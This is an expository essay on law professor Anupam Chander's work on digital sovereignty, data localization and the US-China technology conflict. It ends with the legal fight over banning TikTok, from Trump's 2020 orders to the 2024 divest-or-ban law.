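# Anupam Chander on digital sovereignty and the technology conflict between the US and China

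## What Chander means by digital sovereignty

Anupam Chander is a professor of law and technology at Georgetown University. He studies how governments regulate new technologies across borders, and since 2020 much of his writing has dealt with how the United States and China shut out each other's technology companies. According to Georgetown Law, he practiced law in New York and Hong Kong and later directed the California International Law Center at UC Davis. He has received research awards from Google, and ITIF, a technology policy think tank, lists him as a board member on its page *Anupam Chander*. Both connections are relevant because he argues for open digital markets.

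Chander's work on digital sovereignty began with trade. *The Electronic Silk Road* (2013) described the internet as a trade route for services. A driver in Marrakesh who asks Apple's voice assistant for directions is importing a service from California, even if no money changes hands. Such trade makes it hard to tell whose law applies. Kazaa, once the leading file-sharing system, had a Swedish and a Danish founder, programmers in Estonia, an operating base in Australia and a legal home in Vanuatu. Chander argued that a country should be able to import a service without also importing the law of the place it came from. To do so, its government must be able to make foreign companies obey local rules. *Data Sovereignty* (Oxford University Press, 2023), which Chander edited with Haochen Sun, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, is about this ability.

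In the 1990s many people who thought about the internet expected states to lose this ability. *Sovereignty 2.0*, Chander and Sun's (2023) introduction to the volume, begins with John Perry Barlow, the Grateful Dead lyricist turned internet activist, who told the world's governments that "you have no sovereignty where we gather." The programmer John Gilmore had already given an engineering reason, that the network treats censorship as damage and routes around it. His claim had some basis, because the network's military forerunners were meant to survive a nuclear war and so were designed without a central point of control. In 1996 the legal scholars David Johnson and David Post also questioned whether territorial regulation was legitimate. They argued that an online event touches every place at once, so no one territory's residents have a better claim to regulate it than any others. Jack Goldsmith,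 also a legal scholar, answered two years later that conflicts between jurisdictions are much older than the internet and that international law has ways of managing them.

Events supported Goldsmith's view. Governments could regulate the internet without a central switch because cables and servers are located in some country's territory, and the companies that run them want to do business there. In 2021 France fined Google $593 million for disobeying an order to negotiate payment with news publishers, and Luxembourg fined Amazon $887 million for data protection violations. Nigeria banned Twitter after the company deleted a post by the Nigerian president. Chander and Sun (2021) write in the first version of *Sovereignty 2.0* that governments have settled the old question of who, if anyone, should regulate the internet: "they all will." The question of how to regulate it remains open.

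### The definition and its rivals

Chander and Sun define digital sovereignty broadly, as the application of traditional state sovereignty to the online domain. It includes control over data crossing the border, whether through filters or through data localization (a legal requirement to keep data in the country or a limit on sending it abroad). It also includes rules on speech, such as measures against fake news, and rules on which technologies people may use. They use the term descriptively, so a state that fines a company for leaking its citizens' medical records is exercising digital sovereignty, and so is a state that blocks a newspaper's website. App bans also fall under this definition, so when Chander later attacks them, he is objecting to one use of digital sovereignty rather than to digital sovereignty as such.

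Andrew Woods, a law professor whose work Chander and Sun draw on, gives a tighter account. He says data sovereignty has the same elements as any state sovereignty: supreme control, over a territory, independent of other sovereigns. He distinguishes two kinds of power. A state can compel compliance, which leaves a company free to design its service as it likes as long as it obeys government demands. A court order to hand over a suspect's emails would be an example. Or the state can control the means of compliance by telling the company how to operate, as it would with a rule that all emails must be stored on local servers.

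Chander and Sun accept that sovereignty is linked to territory. They argue that a government that cannot control the online activities available in its territory has less and less control of the territory itself. They are less sure that sovereignty requires independence from other sovereigns. Several states can, and usually do, give orders to the same firm at the same time, and those orders only occasionally conflict. Following Dan Svantesson, a contributor to the volume, they suggest that sovereignty need not be all or nothing.

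The philosopher Luciano Floridi starts instead with individuals' ownership of their own bodies, choices and data. He extends this idea to digital sovereignty, which he defines as control of data, software, standards and protocols, processes such as cloud computing, hardware, services and infrastructure. By his definition, a country that buys its hardware and cloud services from abroad has lost a good part of its sovereignty, and building domestic replacements looks like the obvious remedy. For Chander and Sun, sovereignty is the power to apply one's law online, so on their view a country can rely on foreign suppliers and remain sovereign, provided they obey its law.

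Chander and Sun take the second view when they discuss a European Parliament study that treats the dominance of foreign platforms as itself a loss of sovereignty. They reply that this is like saying Americans no longer control their streets because people drive Toyotas on them. The comparison is good, but it depends on their condition that local law really does govern the cars. It also works best for cars that send no data back to their makers. Many cars now do, and in *The National Security Internet*, Chander (2026) uses internet-connected cars as a case study of governments' fear of foreign technology.

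The volume's title uses "data sovereignty," but its introduction mostly uses "digital sovereignty," because the editors, Chander and Sun, began with the narrower term and moved to the broader one as they wrote. They found no clear boundary between the two. Data sovereignty could be limited to control over data through privacy, competition and security law, which would make it a part of digital sovereignty, but a government that stops information at the border is regulating data, speech and commerce at once. The narrower term is still more common in scholarship. The editors searched the ProQuest database for material since 2019 and found 919 academic items using "data sovereignty" and 224 using "digital sovereignty."

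### Why governments want it

Chander and Sun find at least three motives for digital sovereignty. Governments want to protect their people, for example by removing illegal material or by enforcing privacy rights against foreign companies. They want to grow a domestic digital industry, sometimes by displacing foreign firms. They also want to control their people by limiting what they can say, read or do.

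These are motives rather than types of law, and a single measure can serve all of them. When Cambodia planned to route all its internet traffic through a national gateway, the government cited national security, tax collection, social order and the protection of national culture. Human Rights Watch saw the plan as an attempt to eliminate the country's remaining internet freedom. An outsider cannot settle such a dispute by reading the rule, and this difficulty underlies Chander and Sun's warnings about abuse.

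### China built it, the United States already had it

Chander and Sun credit China with inventing digital sovereignty. In the mid-1990s, as the country was coming online, its Ministry of Public Security started the Golden Shield Project, an effort to use information technology for policing. China first regulated the physical network, and later software and content. The best-known result is the Great Firewall, which blocks users in China from reaching foreign sites such as Facebook, Twitter and Wikipedia unless they use a virtual private network. It has sometimes blocked these sites for users in other countries too, because Chinese servers that translate website names into numerical addresses accidentally answered their requests.

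China built the machinery of digital sovereignty before it stated the doctrine. In June 2010 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a white paper called "The Internet in China," which placed the internet within Chinese territory "under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty" and asked other countries to respect this. Its language followed China's long-standing diplomatic principle of non-interference in other states' affairs. In 2015 President Xi Jinping extended the point by speaking of each country's right to choose its own path of internet development. In practice China wants states to run the internet's institutions, whereas the United States and its allies have preferred that companies and civil society groups share control.

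Chander uses the white paper to show how far Chinese policy has since moved. The paper treated security as central, but the dangers it listed were kinds of content: rumors, obscenity, superstition, and attacks on ethnic unity or the honor of the state. Over the following decade the government, which had used the firewall to keep ideas out, also began to keep data in. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 required operators of critical information infrastructure to store personal and important data in China, and to pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. Rules issued in 2022 extended the assessment to other companies, including any that handle the personal information of more than a million people and want to send such information abroad. After businesses complained, the regulator exempted many smaller transfers in 2024.

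China also promotes its technology abroad through the Digital Silk Road, a part of its Belt and Road investment program that supports joint projects with developing countries in internet infrastructure, e-commerce and artificial intelligence. (Chander and Sun connect the name with the title of Chander's 2013 book.) China gains export markets and influence, while its partners gain internet access but become dependent on China. This dependence worries many Western governments, who fear surveillance by Beijing or by the partner governments. In Senegal, for example, President Macky Sall hoped to guarantee his country's digital sovereignty by building a national data center with a Chinese loan and equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. That plan is close to a contradiction under Floridi's definition of digital sovereignty, but it need not be under Chander and Sun's, as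 long as Senegal's law governs what happens inside the data center.

The United States could exert control over the internet without building a firewall. It had digital sovereignty "by default," in Chander and Sun's phrase, because most of the big internet companies were American and subject to ordinary American law from the start. The Federal Trade Commission, the country's consumer protection agency, was already pursuing the web-hosting company GeoCities over privacy failures in 1998. Prosecutors who wanted Americans' data could usually get it through the same legal process they used for other evidence, because the servers were in the country. A key directory of domain names is also in Virginia, which helped the government seize domains. One federal operation had seized 1,719 by 2013, many of them belonging to sites accused of selling counterfeits or pirated films.

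The phrase "by default" explains why American officials could criticize digital sovereignty without noticing that they had it. It fits less well where the United States had to act to assert that sovereignty. When Microsoft refused to hand prosecutors emails that it stored in Ireland, Congress changed the law to require American companies to produce data they hold abroad. The phrase also implies that this kind of sovereignty lasts only while the platforms Americans use are American, a limit that Chander and Sun do not dwell on.

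Meanwhile, the United States argued abroad for open borders. In *Protecting the Global Internet from Technology Cold Wars*, a 2021 column for Communications of the ACM, Chander traces this policy through two speeches. In 2000, President Bill Clinton scoffed that China's attempt to control the internet was "like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall." He was arguing for normal trade relations with China and its entry into the World Trade Organization. CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* explains that the speech rested on a theory that economic integration would in time bring political liberalization. In January 2010, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton added a "freedom to connect" to the four freedoms Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed in 1941. Next TV's *Hillary Clinton Says Internet Freedom Is Crucial* reported that she compared it to freedom of assembly and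 held that governments should not stop people from reaching websites or each other. China published its white paper less than five months later.

Chander presents the American position as principled, and the speeches support him. The position also benefited American business. A State Department fact sheet on the 2010 speech listed economic growth among the reasons the free flow of information served American interests, and in 2021 the US Trade Representative was still complaining that European digital sovereignty measures might unfairly target large American suppliers. The US gave up little by asking other countries to keep open a market that American companies dominated. The policy was first seriously tested when a Chinese-owned app attracted a mass American audience, and in 2020 President Trump moved to ban it.

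### Europe, Russia and the Global South

The loudest calls for digital sovereignty have come from Europe. French leaders worried about Google and Yahoo in 2006 and about American cloud companies by 2010, and the German government made digital sovereignty a guiding theme of its European policy in 2020. The EU's main tool is data protection law, which binds foreign companies that target people in the EU. Chander notes that this law restricts sending data abroad to protect individual rights, while China and the US do so for national security, though the EU's barriers may prove just as hard to cross. European leaders disagree about whether digital sovereignty should favor European companies. In 2021 Angela Merkel and three other heads of government warned against protectionism, while Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, wanted European data to go to European companies first.

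Russia at first welcomed the internet as a way to make its economy less dependent on natural resources. It changed course after the Arab Spring of 2011 showed that online organizing could help bring down governments. A law in force since 2015 requires companies to keep Russians' personal data in databases inside the country, and a 2019 law gave the state broad powers to monitor and restrict traffic. Chander and Sun point out that Russia's own search engine, email services and social networks make it easier to block foreign ones. Russia blocked Facebook in March 2022, weeks after invading Ukraine.

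Developing countries fear a new colonialism in which they supply data as raw material and buy it back as finished services. A draft South African policy of 2021 declared all data generated in the country to be South Africa's property, wherever the company that collected it was based. Governments with less leverage over foreign platforms are also more likely to cut off access. Uganda shut down its entire internet on the eve of an election in January 2021, and President Yoweri Museveni explained that Facebook had deleted accounts friendly to his government.

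## How the same state powers can protect people or repress them

Uganda shut down its internet before an election, and France fined Google for defying an order to negotiate with publishers. Both governments were exercising digital sovereignty. Chander and Sun (2023) argue in *Data Sovereignty* that this power is a double-edged sword, which democracies cannot do without but which also helps governments that want to dominate their people. Their argument starts from how sovereignty over the internet differs from ordinary sovereignty.

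### What changes when sovereignty goes online

One of the four differences Chander and Sun find is that digital sovereignty nearly always affects foreigners. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop showing Nazi material to people in France, and Yahoo removed it for everyone. Microsoft later extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European rules through the market the "Brussels effect." Customers may benefit when the rule protects privacy, but censorship can spread in the same way. Chander and Sun fear an internet that combines the restrictions of every country.

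Governments exercise digital sovereignty mainly against companies, because companies hold the data and moderate the speech. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN, the California body that manages internet domain names, to revoke Russia's. ICANN refused, and the struggle moved to online platforms. YouTube suspended Russian state-backed channels. Russia blocked Facebook and could still rely on VKontakte, the country's most popular social network, which state-owned Gazprom had taken over in 2021. A government with that much control over a platform can have it promote the official account of events and delete posts that contradict it.

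The state can also see far more of its people's lives. Chander and Sun borrow the idea of "legibility", a state's ability to understand its population, from the historian James C. Scott. Scott used it to explain why well-meaning government planners had failed so badly in the twentieth century, but Chander and Sun worry more about control. Companies record what people read, buy and say for commercial reasons, and a government that obtains those records can watch people more closely than any earlier government could.

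Digital sovereignty lends itself to protectionism. In most countries the largest internet companies are foreign, so a rule aimed at large platforms also helps their domestic rivals. In 2021 French President Emmanuel Macron said he wanted Europe to have ten technology companies worth €100 billion each by 2030. Some observers also suspected that Facebook had influenced the American campaign against TikTok.

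Some of these differences are matters of degree. States regulated foreign banks and favored domestic manufacturers long before the internet, and the link with protectionism would weaken if the leading companies were spread more evenly around the world. The surveillance power is much harder to match offline. Chander and Sun's warning about repression rests mostly on that power and on a government's ability to gain it by pressuring a few companies.

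### Why the text of a rule settles so little

The human rights scholar Louis Henkin wanted lawyers to stop using the word "sovereignty" because governments used it to deflect outsiders' questions about how they treated their own people. Chander and Sun keep the word but think his worry is even more serious online.

Anupam Chander argues that observers apply a double standard to digital sovereignty. They tend to welcome it in rich countries as protection and deplore it in poorer ones as repression. When India stopped Mastercard from issuing new cards in 2021 because the company had not stored its data in the country, press reports called the step "egregious." Europeans who object to sending data abroad usually get credit for defending privacy. Hong Kong caused alarm by requiring people to register SIM cards under their real names, though some 155 countries, including France and Germany, have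 similar rules.

The EU requires many foreign companies that handle Europeans' data to appoint a local representative, and a 2021 Russian law requires internet companies with more than 500,000 daily visitors to open an office in Russia. The requirements are similar, but Chander and Sun consider the Russian one distinctly more dangerous because an authoritarian government can use it to threaten companies that disobey. They also see a risk of retaliation in India, where the government told Twitter to appoint local officers after a quarrel with the company.

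Chander and Sun therefore want legislators to build checks against abuse into internet laws, and they want a strong civil society to watch the regulators. But a government that ignores its courts will also ignore a safeguard in an internet law, so the checks will work best in countries where people need them least. The checks are still worth having in those countries, because most of their examples of dangerous rules come from democracies.

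### Speech: Germany and Austria

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2018, known as NetzDG, applied to social media companies with at least two million users. They had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and repeated failures could bring fines of up to €50 million. The law covered 22 offenses, including calls for violence and defamation. In Germany, even calling someone a jerk can be a crime. Companies had a reason to delete posts when in doubt, because leaving up an illegal post risked a fine, while deleting a lawful one harmed its author rather than the company.

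The legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba adds that such short deadlines virtually force companies to filter posts automatically, and that this filtering also makes surveillance cheaper for the police. She expects companies to adjust their own rules to please regulators and avoid new laws. A politician could then get critical posts taken down without ordering it. The EU's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced NetzDG.

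The Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek sued Facebook for refusing to remove a post that called her a "corrupt oaf" and accused her of belonging to a fascist party. EU law forbids governments to make platforms monitor everything their users post, but it allows monitoring in specific cases. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that an Austrian court could order Facebook to remove the post, and others with equivalent meaning, worldwide. Chander and Sun object that software would have to judge which posts are equivalent and would make many mistakes. They also point out that some politicians really are corrupt or fascist, and they expect other governments to claim the same worldwide power.

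But Chander and Sun side with Austria in rejecting Facebook's argument that only Irish or American law applied to it because it had its headquarters in those countries. Had Facebook won, it could have chosen which speech law Austrians lived under by choosing where to put its headquarters. Chander and Sun would have let Austria enforce its law within Austria, or perhaps within the EU. The Yahoo case shows how hard it is to confine even a modest order to one country, since the French court had asked only for changes in France.

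### Privacy: France and China

In 2016 Michaël Benesty, a French lawyer and machine-learning expert, analyzed asylum decisions and found that some judges rejected almost every request while others accepted most. After a public outcry, France made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use identifiable data about judges to evaluate, analyze or predict their professional conduct. The law protects judges' personal data, but it also makes it harder for an asylum seeker's lawyer to show that a particular judge is hostile to asylum claims.

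Chander and Sun's Chinese example is Didi, the Beijing ride-hailing company, which listed its shares in New York on June 30, 2021. Two days later China's internet regulator announced a cybersecurity review, and on July 4 it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, saying the company was illegally collecting and using personal information. In 2022 the authorities fined Didi $1.2 billion.

Chinese commentators said that the United States might force companies listed there to hand over data. American rules do require these companies to open their audit records to an accounting oversight board. Chander and Sun take the concern seriously because the EU's highest court reasoned similarly in 2020, when it found that American law did too little to protect foreigners' data from American surveillance. They also see the regulator's action as a warning to Chinese companies about who is in charge. Both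 readings can be true, but the regulator acted within days of the American listing, which makes the warning hard to miss.

### National security: spyware for sale

Apart from the attempted TikTok ban of 2020, which American courts halted, Chander and Sun's main security example is the spyware trade. In July 2021 Amnesty International disclosed that customers of NSO Group, an Israeli company, had selected journalists and 14 heads of state as targets for phone hacking. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary appeared to have used the software against investigative reporters. Israel's defense ministry must approve such exports, and NSO says it had the permits, so a legal check in a democracy had done little to protect people in other countries.

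The case supports the broader claim that Chinese technology is not uniquely suited to repression. A government that wants to spy on its critics can buy what it needs from Western suppliers, and two American companies, Cisco and Juniper, helped upgrade China's network in a way that made monitoring easier. These examples are a good reason not to trust technology just because it is Western. They do less to reassure a government that fears Beijing will use Chinese equipment to spy on it, because that fear does not depend on what Western companies sell.

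### Can local law govern a foreign platform?

Chander and Sun's comparison with Toyotas on American roads assumes that local law governs the foreign product in practice. An inspector can easily check whether a car's brakes comply by testing them at the roadside, and they will work in much the same way the next day. But a social media company can change how it ranks posts overnight, from another country, and it can show each user something different, so an inspector who opens the app learns little about what other users see.

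Frank Pasquale, a Cornell law professor who contributed a chapter to the volume, notes that platforms in many countries have fought attempts by governments and litigants to get data about what happens on them. American companies do this in the United States too, so secrecy is also a problem with domestic platforms. This supports Chander and Sun's argument that foreign ownership does not by itself end sovereignty. But foreign ownership can make the problem worse, because a local court may be unable to reach the engineers and records.

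To make a foreign platform as easy to inspect as a car, a state has to acquire powers that it could also abuse. It can demand local offices and local records, or threaten to close its market, as Nigeria did to Twitter. Chander and Sun find the same demands alarming when Russia makes them.

### The case against keeping data at home

Chander had criticized one of these demands, local storage, for years before the volume appeared. *Breaking the Web* (Chander and Le, 2014) argued that requiring local storage gives governments more control over information and cuts people off from knowledge and foreign markets. *Data Nationalism* (Chander and Lê, 2015) developed the argument and covers measures adopted or proposed in 17 countries and the EU. Many governments were then reacting to Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying. That spying had targeted Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and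 she sought the power to make internet companies store data about Brazilians in Brazil.

Chander and Lê argue on economic grounds that localization would prevent many companies from selling services across borders. A business in Accra or Manila with customers in twenty countries might need servers in all twenty. Google could afford this more easily than a start-up, so a policy meant to help poorer countries catch up might keep their companies out of world markets. Consumers at home would also pay more.

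Chander and Lê summarize their political argument as "censorship + data localization = total control." Censorship lets a government decide what people can read, and localization puts records of what they do within its reach. They add that data stored at home remains exposed to foreign spies. How persuasive this argument is depends on which government a person has most reason to fear, which for a Russian dissident is the Russian government but for Rousseff was the US government.

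Kuner (2015), in *Data Nationalism and Its Discontents*, welcomed the wide range of examples in "Data Nationalism" and shared many of its doubts about localization. Cory, Dascoli and Clay (2022), in *The Cost of Data Localization Policies*, later estimated that restrictions on data reduce trade and raise import prices in five Asian economies, which supports the article's economic argument. But a Google research award helped to fund the article, and Google has a commercial interest in open data flows.

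Chander and Lê also define localization broadly, as any measure that specifically burdens the transfer of data abroad. Their definition covers both Kazakhstan's demand for local servers and Malaysia's rule that people must consent before a company sends their data abroad. Henry Gao, a trade lawyer at Singapore Management University, separates transfer limits from local storage rules in his chapter of the volume. Transfer limits apply to domestic and foreign companies alike and may reduce the risk of data breaches. Local storage rules mostly burden foreign companies and can increase that risk, because companies keep copies in several places.

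### Who should have the power instead

Woods sees more value in national control. He wants countries to embrace their legal differences instead of seeking one set of rules, and Chander and Sun quote with approval his view that states are the main source of legitimate rules. Mark Lemley, another law professor, fears this would lead to an internet where the news, the facts and even the maps depend on where the reader is. Chander and Sun accept some of this fragmentation. Their view of the Austrian case suggests that each country may set its own rules but should not impose them on the rest of the world.

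Writers on "data colonialism," including Nick Couldry, Ulises Mejias and Renata Avila Pinto, see data sovereignty as a defense against exploitation by Western and Chinese technology companies. In their view, letting data move freely across borders favors the companies that already profit from it. Mishra (2016), in *Data Localization Laws in a Digital World*, agrees with Chander and Lê that data localization is a harmful trade barrier, but argues that a purely economic analysis misses governments' differing reasons for it.

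In her chapter on India in the Oxford volume, Mishra describes how the anti-colonial remedy can go wrong. Indian draft policies compare data to oil and make the government trustee of the data on the people's behalf. Mishra finds few safeguards to ensure ordinary Indians would share in the benefits, and she thinks the policies serve powerful domestic companies. She also warns smaller countries against copying India, since they lack its huge market. Other proposals would bypass the state. The Māori Data Sovereignty Network wants Māori to control data about themselves, and Anne Cheung, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argues in the volume for giving individuals effective control of their own data.

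So many parties claim digital sovereignty that the meaning of the term becomes a problem. In *Data geopolitics*, a review in *Science*, Greenbaum (2023) called the volume insightful but identified the lack of a precise definition as a central difficulty. He also found its account of proposed American legislation "already somewhat dated." Svantesson writes more bluntly in his chapter that people who speak of digital sovereignty often just mean control, and that they use the prestige of a legal concept to pursue it. The French law on judges supports his point, since it involved no foreign company or cross-border data and can be described fully without mentioning sovereignty.

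Pasquale accepts the language of sovereignty but applies it to companies. Amazon settles disputes between buyers and sellers, and Airbnb increasingly regulates short-term rentals in place of city officials. He calls this "functional sovereignty," meaning rule over an activity instead of a territory. Leaving does little to help a merchant whose customers are all on Amazon. He argues that when governments retreat, power may pass "to less accountable actors." Chander and Sun agree that governments must discipline these companies, so they and Pasquale disagree about whether governments or companies pose the greater danger. Pasquale has proposed requiring platforms to carry certain speech, which would limit a company's power to censor but also give the state a say in what the company publishes.

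Gao finds the same choice in trade agreements. American agreements have guaranteed free data flows and banned local storage rules. He calls this approach "firm sovereignty" because it leaves companies in control. He calls China's approach "state sovereignty" and the EU's "individual sovereignty," because the EU allows free data flows subject to people's privacy rights. Gao traces these positions partly to commercial interests. The ten largest digital trading companies he lists are all American or Chinese, and he says Europe's privacy rules could be seen as protectionism. His scheme makes it harder to treat open data flows as neutral, because they too put someone in charge. But he doubts the differences will last. China has begun to accept some trade commitments on data flows, and to him the United States seemed to be copying China when it tried to ban TikTok and WeChat.

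## The security case against TikTok and Chander's objections

On July 31, 2020, President Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One that he was banning TikTok from the United States. TikTok shows each user a stream of short videos, which its software selects based on what that user has watched. Its parent company, ByteDance, is based in Beijing. By 2024 about 170 million Americans used the app each month. The government's case against TikTok had two parts, which changed little between 2020 and 2024.

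### What the government feared

The government made its fullest public case against TikTok when it defended the 2024 law requiring ByteDance to sell the app or have it banned in the country. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that first heard the challenge, set out the evidence in detail.

The US government's first claim was that China could compel ByteDance to hand over Americans' data. TikTok records what people watch and search for in the app and roughly where they are. With permission, it also reads their phone contacts. Chinese law requires companies to help the security services, and American officials testified that even nominally private Chinese companies "do not operate with independence from the government." The officials also pointed out that China's hackers had taken personnel files from the federal government and financial data on 147 million Americans from a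 credit-reporting agency. The US government feared that TikTok's records would help China track or blackmail federal employees.

The government's second claim was that China could use the app to censor or spread propaganda. ByteDance engineers in China help write the software that chooses the videos, so Beijing could have the company quietly bury some and promote others. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had done this in the United States. It relied on reports that ByteDance had censored content in other countries at China's demand, and on the presence of a Communist Party committee inside the company. In 2022 the committee had at least 138 members in the Beijing office, some of them senior managers. The judges found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content on China's orders.

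### The dangerous waters theory

Chander answered the 2020 version of this case in his 2021 Communications of the ACM column. He calls the reasoning behind the data claim the "dangerous waters" theory, which holds that data is unsafe once a company with foreign ties has it, because a foreign government might obtain it. He saw the same reasoning in *Schrems II*, the July 2020 ruling in which the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, giving Europeans reason to think their data was unsafe there. Trump announced his ban two weeks later, when Americans were hearing that their own data was unsafe in China.

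European regulators went further in 2021. Bavaria's data protection authority stopped the use of MailChimp, an American email service, and Portugal's stopped the transfer of census data to Cloudflare, an American network company. The EU's data protection supervisor opened an inquiry into public bodies' use of Amazon's cloud and Microsoft Office. Chander mocked the idea that Word could be a weapon.

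Given this comparison, Americans who think the European ruling was overblown have to explain why TikTok is different. They have two possible answers. One is that the European court was enforcing privacy rights when it asked whether Europeans had adequate protection against American surveillance, whereas Trump's order did not rest on individual rights at all. The other is that the US government regards China as an adversary, whereas Europe and the United States are allies. This second answer replaces the general dangerous waters theory with a narrower one, in which the danger comes from particular governments. Congress adopted the narrower theory in 2024, and some of Chander's objections are much stronger against the general one.

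### Chander's objections

Chander argues that if the legal power to compel companies to produce data they hold abroad were enough to make a country dangerous, few countries would be safe. The United States has this power under the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed after Microsoft's dispute over emails in Ireland, and Australia and Serbia have similar laws. His objection is weaker against a theory limited to adversaries. Chander himself notes that the American law has extensive procedural safeguards, and the US government complained that companies in China have no comparable protection.

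He also argues that the theory would reach American companies such as Apple, which operates in China and is therefore also subject to the power of Chinese authorities. The D.C. Circuit replied that TikTok had not named any company that ran a comparable platform and had equivalent ties to China, and that legislators may deal with their most pressing concern first. That is a fair answer in court, but Chander's objection is still a good one as a matter of policy, because meeting it requires the government to say how much exposure to China is too much. Congress chose a 20 percent ownership stake as one test, but ownership is a weak measure of how easily Beijing could pressure an American company that depends on Chinese factories and customers.

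Chander's argument from American law is his weakest. The Stored Communications Act bars companies from giving the contents of communications to foreign authorities except in narrow circumstances, so TikTok could not lawfully have handed over everything. But a list of the videos someone has watched is not the contents of a communication in the ordinary sense, and a legal ban does little to stop people willing to break it secretly. A congressional report cited by the D.C. Circuit described public reporting that ByteDance employees had used TikTok data to monitor the locations of particular Americans. In the Supreme Court case *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), Justice Neil Gorsuch cited evidence that Chinese agents would not fear American penalties.

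The data broker objection is much stronger. Chander points out that even weather apps collect people's locations and sell them to brokers, who resell them to governments. Intelligence services can also steal data, as hackers, probably Russian, did through software from the company SolarWinds. If China has these other sources, a ban on TikTok may harm Americans a great deal while protecting them very little. Congress partly conceded the point in 2024 when it passed a separate law to stop brokers from selling sensitive data to adversary countries. That law weakens the objection somewhat, but Chander considers it very limited, and it doesn't address hacking. Still, a government can reasonably cut off one source of data before it cuts off the others.

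Chander adds that TikTok was an odd target because people mostly use it in public, posting videos for strangers to watch. He quotes the comedian Jimmy Fallon's joke that China would learn "which Americans can and can't dance." He later qualified the point on a panel published as *Understanding the DC Circuit Court's Decision on TikTok* (Brennen, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), acknowledging that outsiders cannot see what people browse inside the app but calling this a very limited set of data. Even if it is limited, it is the sensitive part, since what people watch alone can reveal more than what they choose to post. Contact lists are another problem because they expose people who have never used TikTok.

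Two more of Chander's points answer the security claim less well. A ban did undercut American objections to data localization abroad, but a government facing a real threat might accept that diplomatic damage. In 2021 Chander read the Biden administration's reluctance to pursue the ban as a sign that Trump had exaggerated the threat, but Biden later signed a ban on TikTok on government devices and the 2024 law.

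Nearly all of this is about data. On propaganda, the column discusses an American teenager whose account TikTok suspended after she used an eyelash tutorial to criticize China's treatment of the Uyghurs. TikTok apologized and restored the account, and posts with the hashtag #uyghur later drew 82.5 million views. TikTok therefore had not banned the subject, though its software may still have given those posts less exposure than others.

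### Why the 2020 ban failed

Trump used two powers against TikTok. On August 6, 2020, he invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president block foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. His order gave Americans 45 days to stop doing business with ByteDance. The Commerce Department then listed the services it would prohibit, including hosting and app store distribution, which the app needed to keep running. A parallel order targeted WeChat, a Chinese messaging app popular with Chinese Americans.

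On August 14, 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business within 90 days. The order was based on a review by CFIUS, the committee of senior officials that examines foreign acquisitions for security risks. CFIUS had jurisdiction because in 2017 ByteDance had bought Musical.ly, a California company that it later merged into TikTok. CFIUS had no jurisdiction over WeChat because WeChat's owner had made no such purchase.

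Two federal judges blocked the IEEPA prohibitions. IEEPA exempts personal communications and "informational materials," and TikTok's videos appeared to be both. Jeydel and Egan (2021), in *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, describe how Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania relied on these exemptions in October 2020, in a suit brought by people who made videos for the app. In Washington, Judge Carl Nichols, a Trump appointee, blocked the ban on new downloads and then extended his order to the remaining prohibitions, as he explains in *Tiktok Inc. v. Trump*. Neither judge had to decide whether the ban violated the First Amendment. No court struck down the CFIUS order, and the D.C. Circuit suspended that case in February 2021 while the new administration negotiated with TikTok.

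In *Trump v. TikTok*, Chander (2023) treats the outcome as a success for the "National Security Constitution," the legal scholar Harold Koh's name for the checks that courts and Congress place on a president even in matters of security. He thinks Trump's conduct shows why these checks are necessary. TikTok users had embarrassed the president that summer. The comedian Sarah Cooper drew millions of views by lip-syncing to his remarks. Fewer than 6,500 supporters came to his Tulsa rally after TikTok users claimed tickets they didn't plan to use. Chander compares the ban to the John Adams administration's prosecution of an unfriendly newspaper publisher under the Sedition Act. Trump also said that he wanted a "very American" buyer and that the Treasury should get a large share of the sale price.

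This history is a good reason to distrust Trump's motives, but it does not show whether the threat was real. The check that Chander praises was also narrower than his account may suggest. The judges held that Congress had not given the president this power, which left Congress free to grant it. They did enforce that limit even though the president had declared an emergency. The Supreme Court ruled similarly in February 2026, holding 6–3 that IEEPA did not authorize Trump's tariffs. But as The Volokh Conspiracy's *My New Dispatch Article on the Tariff Decision, its Implications* (2026) points out, the justices left open an important question about how far courts may review a president's use of emergency powers.

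### Congress supplies the power

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The law barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok after January 19, 2025 unless ByteDance carried out a "qualified divestiture." A sale qualified only if the president determined that no foreign adversary still controlled the app and that its American business had no operational relationship with ByteDance, including any cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The law named ByteDance and TikTok and let the president add other large apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

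Chander could no longer argue that the president lacked authority, so he turned to the Constitution. In *TikTok law threatening a ban if the app isn't sold* (2024), Chander and Gautam Hans, a law professor at Cornell, argued that the law was a massive prior restraint, meaning a government measure that stops speech before it happens. TikTok's American subsidiary has a First Amendment right to choose which videos it publishes, and they thought forcing a change of owner was a way to change those choices. Mike Gallagher, the law's main author in the House, had told the New York Times that propaganda was his principal concern. Chander and Hans asked readers to imagine the government ordering Jeff Bezos to sell the Washington Post because of what he might print. They also wanted the government to publish its secret evidence.

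The Bezos comparison shows what is disturbing about the law but leaves out China. Congress did not object to ByteDance's own opinions, and it has long limited foreign control of radio licenses without telling American owners what to broadcast. The D.C. Circuit relied on that tradition when it upheld the law in December 2024. It assumed that the strictest constitutional test applied, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly drawn law, and found that both the data and propaganda claims passed.

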